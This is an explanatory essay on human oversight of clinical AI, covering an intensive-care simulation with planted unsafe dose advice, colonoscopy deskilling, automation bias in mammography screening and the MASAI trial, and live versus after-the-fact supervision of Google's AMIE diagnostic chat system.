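*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop an AI that recommended dangerous doses. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctor examined the patient and chose the next hour's doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw the AI's recommended doses, could revise their own, and had to say whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

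The researchers invented all the advice. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones (extreme overdoses or underdoses). Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, which also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reason that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected the unsafe advice, but the experiment did not test that.

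These are good results for a doctor working alone, but the set-up probably helped. The doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on patients during treatment. A third of the recommendations they saw were unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and the experimenters asked them each time whether to stop the AI. In an ordinary shift, a doctor might go weeks without seeing dangerous advice, and nobody would ask her whether to stop the AI. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the stopping rate may look too high because they used extreme doses, which are easier to spot than doses that are only somewhat wrong.

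Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. But they didn't look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. They apparently recognised a strange dose by comparing it with what they would have given, which fits the argument that an overseer needs to be able to do the job herself.

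Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Overall, doctors asked in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that juniors might need access to a senior colleague before they use some of these tools. But a colleague can also make things worse. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to talk the doctor out of the decision. Two junior doctors who had stopped the AI changed their minds and let it go ahead.

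### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

If doctors catch bad AI advice by comparing it with their own judgment, they need to keep that judgment sharp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

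After the centres introduced the AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

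Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower in the later period. Because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, a seasonal change or some other difference between the periods could explain the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, but doctors found so few that the study could easily have missed a difference.

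A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between the first and last periods almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period, so the result for experienced doctors is more reliable.

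The two studies used different measures and different AI products, and neither settles the matter. If the Polish drop is real, it casts doubt on a popular remedy suggested by Bainbridge, which is for operators to do regular spells of manual work to keep their skills fresh. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell on those colonoscopies. Both studies tested how well doctors work alone, which is only part of oversight. Neither measured how often doctors using the AI find polyps that it failed to mark.

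### When correction makes care worse

Most of these objections assume that patients would be safer if the doctor checked more carefully. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors challenge that assumption. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it will also be better than doctors and AI together, because doctors will overrule it when it is right.

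A doctor's review can reduce errors when an AI is often wrong but add errors when the AI improves, even if her own skill stays the same. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrules. The final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*, so her review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. Suppose she corrects half of the wrong outputs and wrongly overrules 4% of the right ones. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, she corrects 50 and adds 36 new errors, which leaves 86. If a better AI gets only 20 wrong, she corrects 10 and adds about 39, which leaves about 49 errors instead of the 20 there would have been without her review.

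The value of doctors' oversight depends on how serious each error is. If only 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved as they did in the intensive care simulation, they would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Oversight can still be worthwhile in that situation, because a doctor who rejects a safe dose will usually give another safe dose, whereas an extreme overdose may kill. Wrong overrides are more harmful in the thyroid case, where a doctor who overrules a correct warning leaves a cancer untreated.

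The JAMA essay relies partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. According to Medical Economics, people working with AI did better than people alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where it outperformed them. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did not outperform AI alone. The essay attributes the problem partly to experts' distrust of algorithms and partly to loss of skill, though the evidence on skill loss in colonoscopy is mixed.

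The paper concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that AI still behaves unpredictably in some tests. Its authors expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in that outcome. Neal Khosla runs the healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The essay's argument also applies to a separate overseer, since a second doctor can overrule a correct output too. It applies much less to people who review many results together, as in the audits Price proposes, because they can find a faulty tool without reversing individual decisions. Removing the doctor would also raise the question of who is responsible for the remaining errors. Regulation and liability still assume that a human supervises the AI, as the medical reference service epocrates notes in its summary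 of the essay.

In October 2026 Microsoft published evidence on whether AI already outperforms doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in Science, presented a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네* that Microsoft tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. It diagnosed 83% correctly, compared with 22% for general physicians without reference materials and 36% for those with textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

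These results strongly support the claim that AI can beat a generalist at diagnosis. The emergency cases matter more for everyday care than the famous puzzles, which hospitals would normally give to specialists or a team. The comparison included no specialists, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report. It also attributes much of the system's improvement to better underlying models, so the gap may well widen.

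The results don't show whether a doctor reviewing the system's diagnoses would have raised or lowered its 83% score, because the reported comparison is between the system and doctors working without it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would have fared better. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To test the essay's claim, that study would need to record the AI's diagnosis before any doctor changed it, then establish whether the AI's diagnosis or the doctor's was right.

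## Breast cancer screening: AI beside the first and second reader

In European breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), a practice that began long before hospitals had AI. Each decides whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. If they disagree, or find the images hard to judge, the case goes to a third reader or to a consensus meeting, where radiologists reassess it and decide together.

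Programmes differ in whether the second reader works independently of the first. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, German screening requires two independent readings. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader sees the first reader's decision. British screening allows either, according to Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists in detecting cancer in breast scans* (2026). German practice resembles the parallel form of the four-eyes principle that the EDPS describes, and Skåne's resembles the sequential form.

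Double reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, 10,000 second readings find about four more cancers. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, and Imperial College London puts the British shortfall at 29%. Much of the interest in AI for screening therefore comes from the hope that it can do some of the second reader's work.

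### The Swedish trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of that idea, as far as its researchers know. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in southern Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Sixteen radiologists read the images for both groups, and before each session they rolled a die to decide which group to read.

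In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to read the images before turning on the marks. The program flagged the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They could send any difficult case to a consensus meeting.

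*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection, recalls and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a clear screening and before the next round, and they tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening.

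| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading met that standard. But the interval includes 1, so the drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 could be due to chance. The phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases" in the headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast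 cancer screening* therefore goes a little beyond the evidence.

Sensitivity, here the share of all cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. But sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found at screening, including any that would never have harmed the woman. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some of those might never have spread, although none of the increase was in the lowest grade.

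### Who oversaw the AI

In the standard group, which did not use AI, the second radiologist checked the first. In the AI group, about 92% of examinations had only one radiologist, who both used the AI and oversaw it. Two radiologists read the riskiest 7%, but both could see the AI's score, and the second also knew the first one's decision.

The score also determined which women got a second reader. If the AI mistakenly gives a cancer a score of 3, the score reassures the radiologist, and she has no second reader who might correct her. She can still ask for a consensus meeting, but only if something in the image worries her.

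Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was rare in a group of images, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was common. In signal detection terms, the score changes the reader's criterion. This works well when the score is right, but a cancer with a low score has to look more suspicious than usual before anyone acts on it.

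Cancers with low scores were also rare. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists found six cancers in 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. A radiologist who read 5,000 of these examinations a year would find about one cancer among them. She has to decide about every image, so she is more active than Mackworth's radar watchers, but she gets very little practice at disagreeing with a low score.

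The radiologists clearly overruled AI alarms. Hernström and colleagues report that they recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high risk scores, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. It is much harder to tell how often they caught cancers that the AI had missed. The six cancers in women with low scores might count, but the radiologist working with the AI was not always the first to notice a possible problem, because about a quarter of recalls among women who scored 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported themselves, such as a lump.

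MASAI compared two whole pathways, so it cannot show how well radiologists oversaw the AI. A very good AI with inattentive overseers could have produced the same totals as a weaker AI with attentive ones. The AI and standard groups also differed in the number of readers, what those readers knew beforehand and the marks they saw. Separating these effects would have required more groups, for example one where two radiologists read every image with AI and another where a single radiologist read without it.

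The setting also limits what other programmes can conclude. All the reading took place at one centre with one AI product, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much over time.

Systemic oversight supported the radiologists during the trial. Staff monitored the overall recall rate, because a fall could have meant readers were missing cancers, and the researchers could have stopped the trial if cancer detection had dropped to 3 per 1,000. The roles still overlapped, because Kristina Lång led the trial and was also one of the readers. Lång and colleagues say that any hospital introducing such a system would need to monitor the algorithm's performance.

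### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers can measure oversight more directly by deliberately giving radiologists wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

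When the AI's suggestion was right, about 80% of ratings were correct, whatever the radiologist's experience. When it was wrong, only 19.8% of ratings by inexperienced radiologists were correct, compared with 24.8% for moderately experienced and 45.5% for very experienced ones, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report on a radiology news site. Even the very experienced radiologists were then wrong more often than right. These figures probably overstate the danger in a clinic, because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong and a rating can be off by one step without changing what happens to the patient.

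A newer British experiment used a real AI product and mistakes it had made. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, to read the same cases with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without it.

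The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 harmless cases that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One explanation is that the AI gave each mark a score, and a low score can reassure a reader about a spot that already worried her. In one normal case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas but scored none above 35%. Six of the ten readers picked out a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it.

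The British result therefore looks more like a general shift towards clearing images than blind obedience to the AI. Clearing more images avoids some false alarms but risks missing cancers. The experiment was small, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, compared with fewer than 1% of British screening images. Still, it suggests that long experience gives readers limited protection against missing a cancer when the AI flags nothing.

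Other studies found experience more protective. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging* (2026), misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage trainees' accuracy on cancer cases, while the accuracy of trainees who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. The early-stage trainees often struggled to rate cancers even when the AI was right, so lack of skill was part of the problem. Outside mammography, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested false alarms on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

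Experienced readers may be better at rejecting a mark they can see than at noticing a cancer the AI didn't mark. A mark gives them something specific to examine, and without one they have to search the whole image for a reason to disagree. But the trainee study doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its senior trainees also resisted misleading advice on cancers.

### Does it help to judge first?

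An obvious remedy is to have radiologists decide before they see the AI's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports a test of this by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. For half the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, and for the other half they gave their own rating first and could then revise it.

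Readers followed the AI's wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before judging (65 of 180). When they judged first, they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% (61 of 180). Judging first apparently made little difference to the final answer, but the two measures aren't quite equivalent. Some readers who saw the AI's advice first might have given the same wrong rating without it, whereas those who switched to its rating after judging had already given the right one.

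Heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI, seemed to help more. When the radiologists had them, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Only six people took part, and half of the examinations showed cancer. Pesapane and colleagues say the results demonstrate that such bias exists and can be reduced, not how often it occurs in screening.

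A radiologist may also change her mind for a good reason. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence in Mammography Interpretation by Radiology Residents* (2026), trainees judged each case and then saw the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A rule against changing any answer would prevent helpful revisions as well as harmful ones.

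Recording the radiologist's first judgment also has a benefit that the Milan figures don't measure. A hospital can count how often she gave up a correct finding after seeing a low AI score, and look for the types of cancer where this happens. Without that record, it can see only that she and the AI agreed. Pesapane and colleagues recommend keeping such a record, along with training based on disagreements between readers and AI.

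### One missed cancer, three designs

A single image illustrates the effect on independence. Suppose the AI wrongly gives a woman's small cancer a low score and marks nothing. Using the medians from the British experiment, a radiologist would have a 71% chance of spotting the cancer without the AI and a 39% chance after seeing its output.

| Design | Who judges the image without the AI | Chance that someone raises the cancer |
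|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, no AI | Both | 92% |
| AI first, two radiologists | Nobody | 63% |
| AI first, one radiologist | Nobody | 39% |
| One radiologist judges, then sees the AI | She does, at first | 71%, but she may then withdraw it |
| AI replaces the second reader | The remaining radiologist | 71% |

A cancer goes unnoticed only if both radiologists miss it. If each has a 29% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.29², or 92%. With a 61% chance of missing it, the result is 1 − 0.61², or 63%. Both figures assume that the radiologists' mistakes are unrelated, so the true chances are probably lower, as with the stadium guards.

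If radiologists see the AI's results before they read the image, adding a second radiologist restores only part of the lost protection, because the AI has influenced both. MASAI partly used this design. Radiologists saw the AI's score before their first look at an image but its marks only afterwards, and only one radiologist read each low-scoring image.

If the radiologist judges first, she is independent only until she sees the AI's answer. A programme could extend her independence by letting her add a suspicion after seeing it, but requiring a colleague's agreement to withdraw one. The woman in the example would then keep her 71% chance of having her case reach a second person. This would probably mean more consensus meetings, which are expensive.

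If the AI replaces the second reader and the remaining radiologist can't see its score, she judges the image independently. If she suspects cancer and the AI does not flag it, the case goes to another radiologist. But if she misses a cancer, there is no second person to catch it. The radiologist who settles disagreements may also see the AI's score, which can then influence the decision.

These figures cover only cancers that the AI misses, which is the worst case for any design that relies on it. The AI may be the only reader to flag a cancer that both radiologists would have missed. A design should therefore be judged on all the images it handles, and the design with less independence has done well on that measure so far.

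Hernström and colleagues compare MASAI's 29% increase in cancer detection with the results of a Swedish and a Hungarian study, in which a single human reading plus AI found 4 to 5% more cancers than double reading without AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), radiologists in the Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, read without seeing the AI's results, and a high AI score sent a case to a consensus discussion even if they had cleared it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that MASAI's larger gain could come from different software or from letting radiologists use the AI's information as they read.

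If the second explanation is right, hiding the AI's output from a radiologist keeps her reading independent but also prevents her from using the output when it is correct. But the studies being compared had different populations, so the comparison can't establish which design is better. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in one reader study, *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*. Showing the AI's output to radiologists raised sensitivity, particularly for the weaker ones, and using the AI as an independent second reader also raised sensitivity without reducing specificity.

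### Decisions about the second reader

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Germany and Denmark have also tried it in routine practice. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. It also reports that detection in the Danish programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain some of the gain.

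Programmes that use AI to allocate readers must choose the score above which a woman's mammogram gets a second reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, points out that this threshold determines how much work is saved. The effect on recalls seems to depend on both the threshold and how radiologists settle disagreements. A manager who raises the threshold to save staff time also decides how many women have only one person overseeing the AI, so that decision deserves the same scrutiny as a change to the software.

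Britain has been more cautious. The UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for the NHS programme, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*, a University of Glasgow release carried by Times Higher Education. The Glasgow researchers compared 17 ways of adding AI to the programme. Using it twice, once in place of the second reader and once as an extra safeguard, gave the best balance of workload and early detection.

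A trial called EDITH, which began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, is testing whether the NHS should change its practice. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme*, gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The researchers randomise whole clinic days. They will compare the cost of the current two readers with the cost of replacing the second reader with AI or using AI to sort cases. *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that at least one radiologist will still read every image, and that the NHS will change its procedures only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice.

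In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment for EDITH but warned that the trial would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The researchers will measure accuracy separately by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status, and they plan to develop a way to monitor the AI after a national rollout.

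## An AI that interviews patients while another doctor supervises

In breast screening, AI mostly takes over part of a second radiologist's work. Google has tried dividing the work differently with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients by text chat about their symptoms and medical history. A doctor who isn't treating the patient supervises the interview. In one study, the doctor watched each chat live. In another, the doctor read it afterwards and decided what advice the patient would receive.

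### A supervisor on the call

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested live supervision at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments chatted with the AI, called AMIE, up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about the complaint and then suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss at the appointment. Research staff sent the transcript and a summary to the provider, the doctor or nurse practitioner who would see the patient.

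A doctor called the "AI supervisor" followed every chat on a video call while the patient shared their screen. Seven internal medicine specialists from the hospital filled this role. They had instructions to stop the chat if they had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. After each chat the supervisor spoke to the patient, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made.

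The supervisor was never the provider who later treated the patient, so the supervisor was separate from both users of the AI, the patient who typed to it and the provider who received its summary.

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, but three times they spoke up during a chat or at the end. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for saying that the patient had yet to have an operation that had already taken place.

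The first of these remarks was arguably the most valuable thing any supervisor did, because AMIE's questions had apparently not ruled out an emergency. It wasn't counted as a safety stop because the chat continued. The three remarks are therefore a better guide than the zero stops to how often a supervisor was useful.

Five of the seven supervisors later described the work in interviews. They mostly observed once a chat was under way, and they spent much of their effort helping patients log in and share their screens. Chats with older patients often took a long time because these patients typed slowly or had long lists of medicines. The supervisors considered AMIE about as capable as a resident (a doctor in specialist training), but warned that patients and clinicians might rely on it too much or fixate on the diagnoses it suggested.

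The treating provider was a second safeguard, since she examined the patient and could correct a wrong suggestion. But in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, providers reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. AMIE had no link to the clinic's record system, so staff had to email the documents. A provider who hadn't read them did not know what AMIE had told the patient and could correct it only if the patient brought it up. On the other hand, AMIE's list of diagnoses could not influence her judgment.

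### What zero stops can show

If supervisors need to stop a share *p* of all chats, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. When *p* is 3%, that chance is about 5%. The Boston result is therefore compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 300 stops in every 10,000 chats.

That limit combines chats from two versions of AMIE. Halfway through the study, the replies became too slow, so the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only about 50 patients used the second version, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% for their chats alone.

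The patients were also safer than average to interview. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, but two patients were found to meet the exclusion criteria only after they had started chatting with AMIE. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE, for example with claims they had found online.

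The supervisors may also have stopped no chats because they missed something. The researchers planted no errors, unlike in the intensive care simulation, so nobody knows what share of dangerous replies the supervisors would have caught. There is some evidence that they didn't miss much. Three doctors who had not supervised the chat rated each transcript, and their median rating of AMIE's accuracy was favourable in every case where they could judge it. But each supervisor watched an average of only about 14 chats over several months, too few to show whether attention fades once the job becomes routine.

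The supervisors also had less to catch than they might in a later version. AMIE drafted a full treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers didn't show these plans to patients or providers. Doctors who rated the plans without being told who had written them rated 2 of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably for safety and none of the providers' plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, supervisors would probably need to step in more often if an AI gave such plans directly to patients.

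### Review after the interview

Live supervision requires a doctor to be free whenever a patient wants to chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that removes this requirement. This version interviews the patient but withholds individual medical advice, which the paper defines as any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to that patient. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice and, if necessary, rewrites the reply before the patient sees it.

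When the interview ends, the system writes a clinical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An overseeing doctor later opens the note, the draft and the full transcript on one screen. She can edit everything except the transcript. She then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor went through the same scenario three times, once with the AI and once with a clinician from each of two comparison groups. The first group was 20 primary care doctors early in their careers. The second was ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants, who are not doctors but are trained to diagnose and treat many conditions. Like the AI, both groups had to withhold advice and write up the case. Twenty doctors with more experience oversaw the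 work without knowing who had done the interview, and independent doctors rated the results.

| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated as free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Top diagnosis correct, by automated rating | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Message approved by the overseer, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
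| Cases where the overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 17% | 20% |

The AI clearly did this job better, but the job was designed for an AI. Doctors normally think through a diagnosis aloud with the patient, and none of the clinicians had trained in withholding advice. Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), warns against concluding that the system is superior to clinicians. The study also had no group of doctors who consulted in their usual way. Only one rater per interview judged whether advice had been withheld, although three raters who labelled earlier AMIE conversations had agreed only 80% of the time.

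The last row of the table matters most for oversight. The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Vedadi and colleagues note that this could partly be regression towards the mean, because a diagnosis that is already good has more room to get worse. The result also fits the JAMA essay's argument that a doctor's corrections help less as the AI improves.

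The overseers did consistently remove details that the AI had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations. But the independent raters judged that in 43% of cases the overseer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

Some of this may be due to the software and the lack of training. The overseers could only send the message or request another consultation, and in interviews they asked for more choices, such as phoning the patient, booking tests or calling an ambulance. They also found the editing mentally demanding, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

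### The comparison with nurse practitioners

The researchers took the idea from how doctors supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although that has no standard method either. Vedadi and colleagues describe three broad arrangements in the United States. Some of these clinicians practise independently. Others have a written agreement with a doctor that sets out what they may do and may let the doctor audit their records or prescriptions. A third group works under direct supervision, where a doctor delegates specific tasks and follows the work more closely.

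AMIE's designers consider their design closest to the written agreement, but it is stricter in one respect. A doctor who audits records usually reads them after the patient has been treated, whereas AMIE's overseer must approve all individual advice before the patient receives it. This is more like the rule in some workplaces that a doctor must co-sign certain prescriptions, tests or referrals, but AMIE's design applies it to everything the patient is told about their diagnosis and treatment.

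At the Boston clinic, nurse practitioners treated patients without direct oversight, residents needed a senior doctor's involvement in the final plan, and AMIE had a doctor watching every line. Supervising a new system most closely is reasonable, but it isn't obvious what would justify giving an AI more freedom later. A nurse practitioner holds a licence and answers for her own mistakes, and a supervising doctor can learn her strengths and weaknesses over the years and loosen the supervision accordingly. An AI can change with a single software update, as AMIE did halfway through the Boston study, so experience with the old version may not apply to the new one.

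Mandatory approval also makes the doctor part of the process she is supposed to oversee. In Baum and Laux's terms, AMIE's later reviewer is a gate, because no advice goes out without her approval, while the Boston supervisor was a switch. AMIE's reviewer settles the diagnosis, edits the plan and takes responsibility for both. She does largely what a treating doctor does, but without having met the patient.

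The doctor therefore takes no part in the interview but still makes the decision. In doing so she is both operator and overseer, and she sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own. She is exposed to automation bias, much like doctors who oversee the AI tools they use, and she knows less about the patient than they do. A clinic that wanted a separate check on her decisions would need someone else to review a sample of the messages she approved, much as the independent raters did in the study.

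### What each design costs and catches

Reviewing an AMIE interview took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. If a full text consultation takes 20 minutes, a doctor can complete nine in three hours. At 12 minutes per review, she could review 15 patients' interviews in the same time. A supervisor who watched each 20-minute chat live and then talked to the patient for five minutes would complete only seven.

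Those seven patients would still need their appointments. Unless AMIE's summaries make the appointments much shorter, having one doctor supervise each chat live takes more medical staff time than using no AI. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that live supervision is resource-intensive and present it as a possible gold standard for safety. That suits a first trial better than a busy clinic. One supervisor could save time by watching several chats at once, but she would have to divide her attention.

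Live supervision takes more staff time, but it lets a doctor act sooner. In one of the simulated cases, a 47-year-old woman described burning stomach pain and vomiting. When AMIE summarised her account and asked whether it had missed anything, she added that the vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. A live supervisor could have sent her to hospital immediately. A later reviewer would learn of it only on opening the file. Until then, her safety would depend on the AI telling her to seek urgent care, even though it is instructed not to give individual advice.

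| Problem | Live supervisor | Later reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient describes an emergency | Can act during the chat | Learns of it when she opens the file |
| The AI suggests a wrong diagnosis | Can correct it once the patient has seen it | Can remove it before the patient sees it |
| The AI forgets an important question | Can ask it before the call ends | Has to arrange another consultation |
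| The chat upsets the patient | Can stop the chat | Can only respond afterwards |
| The AI makes the same mistake with many patients | Sees only her own share of the chats | Sees more cases, but still one at a time |

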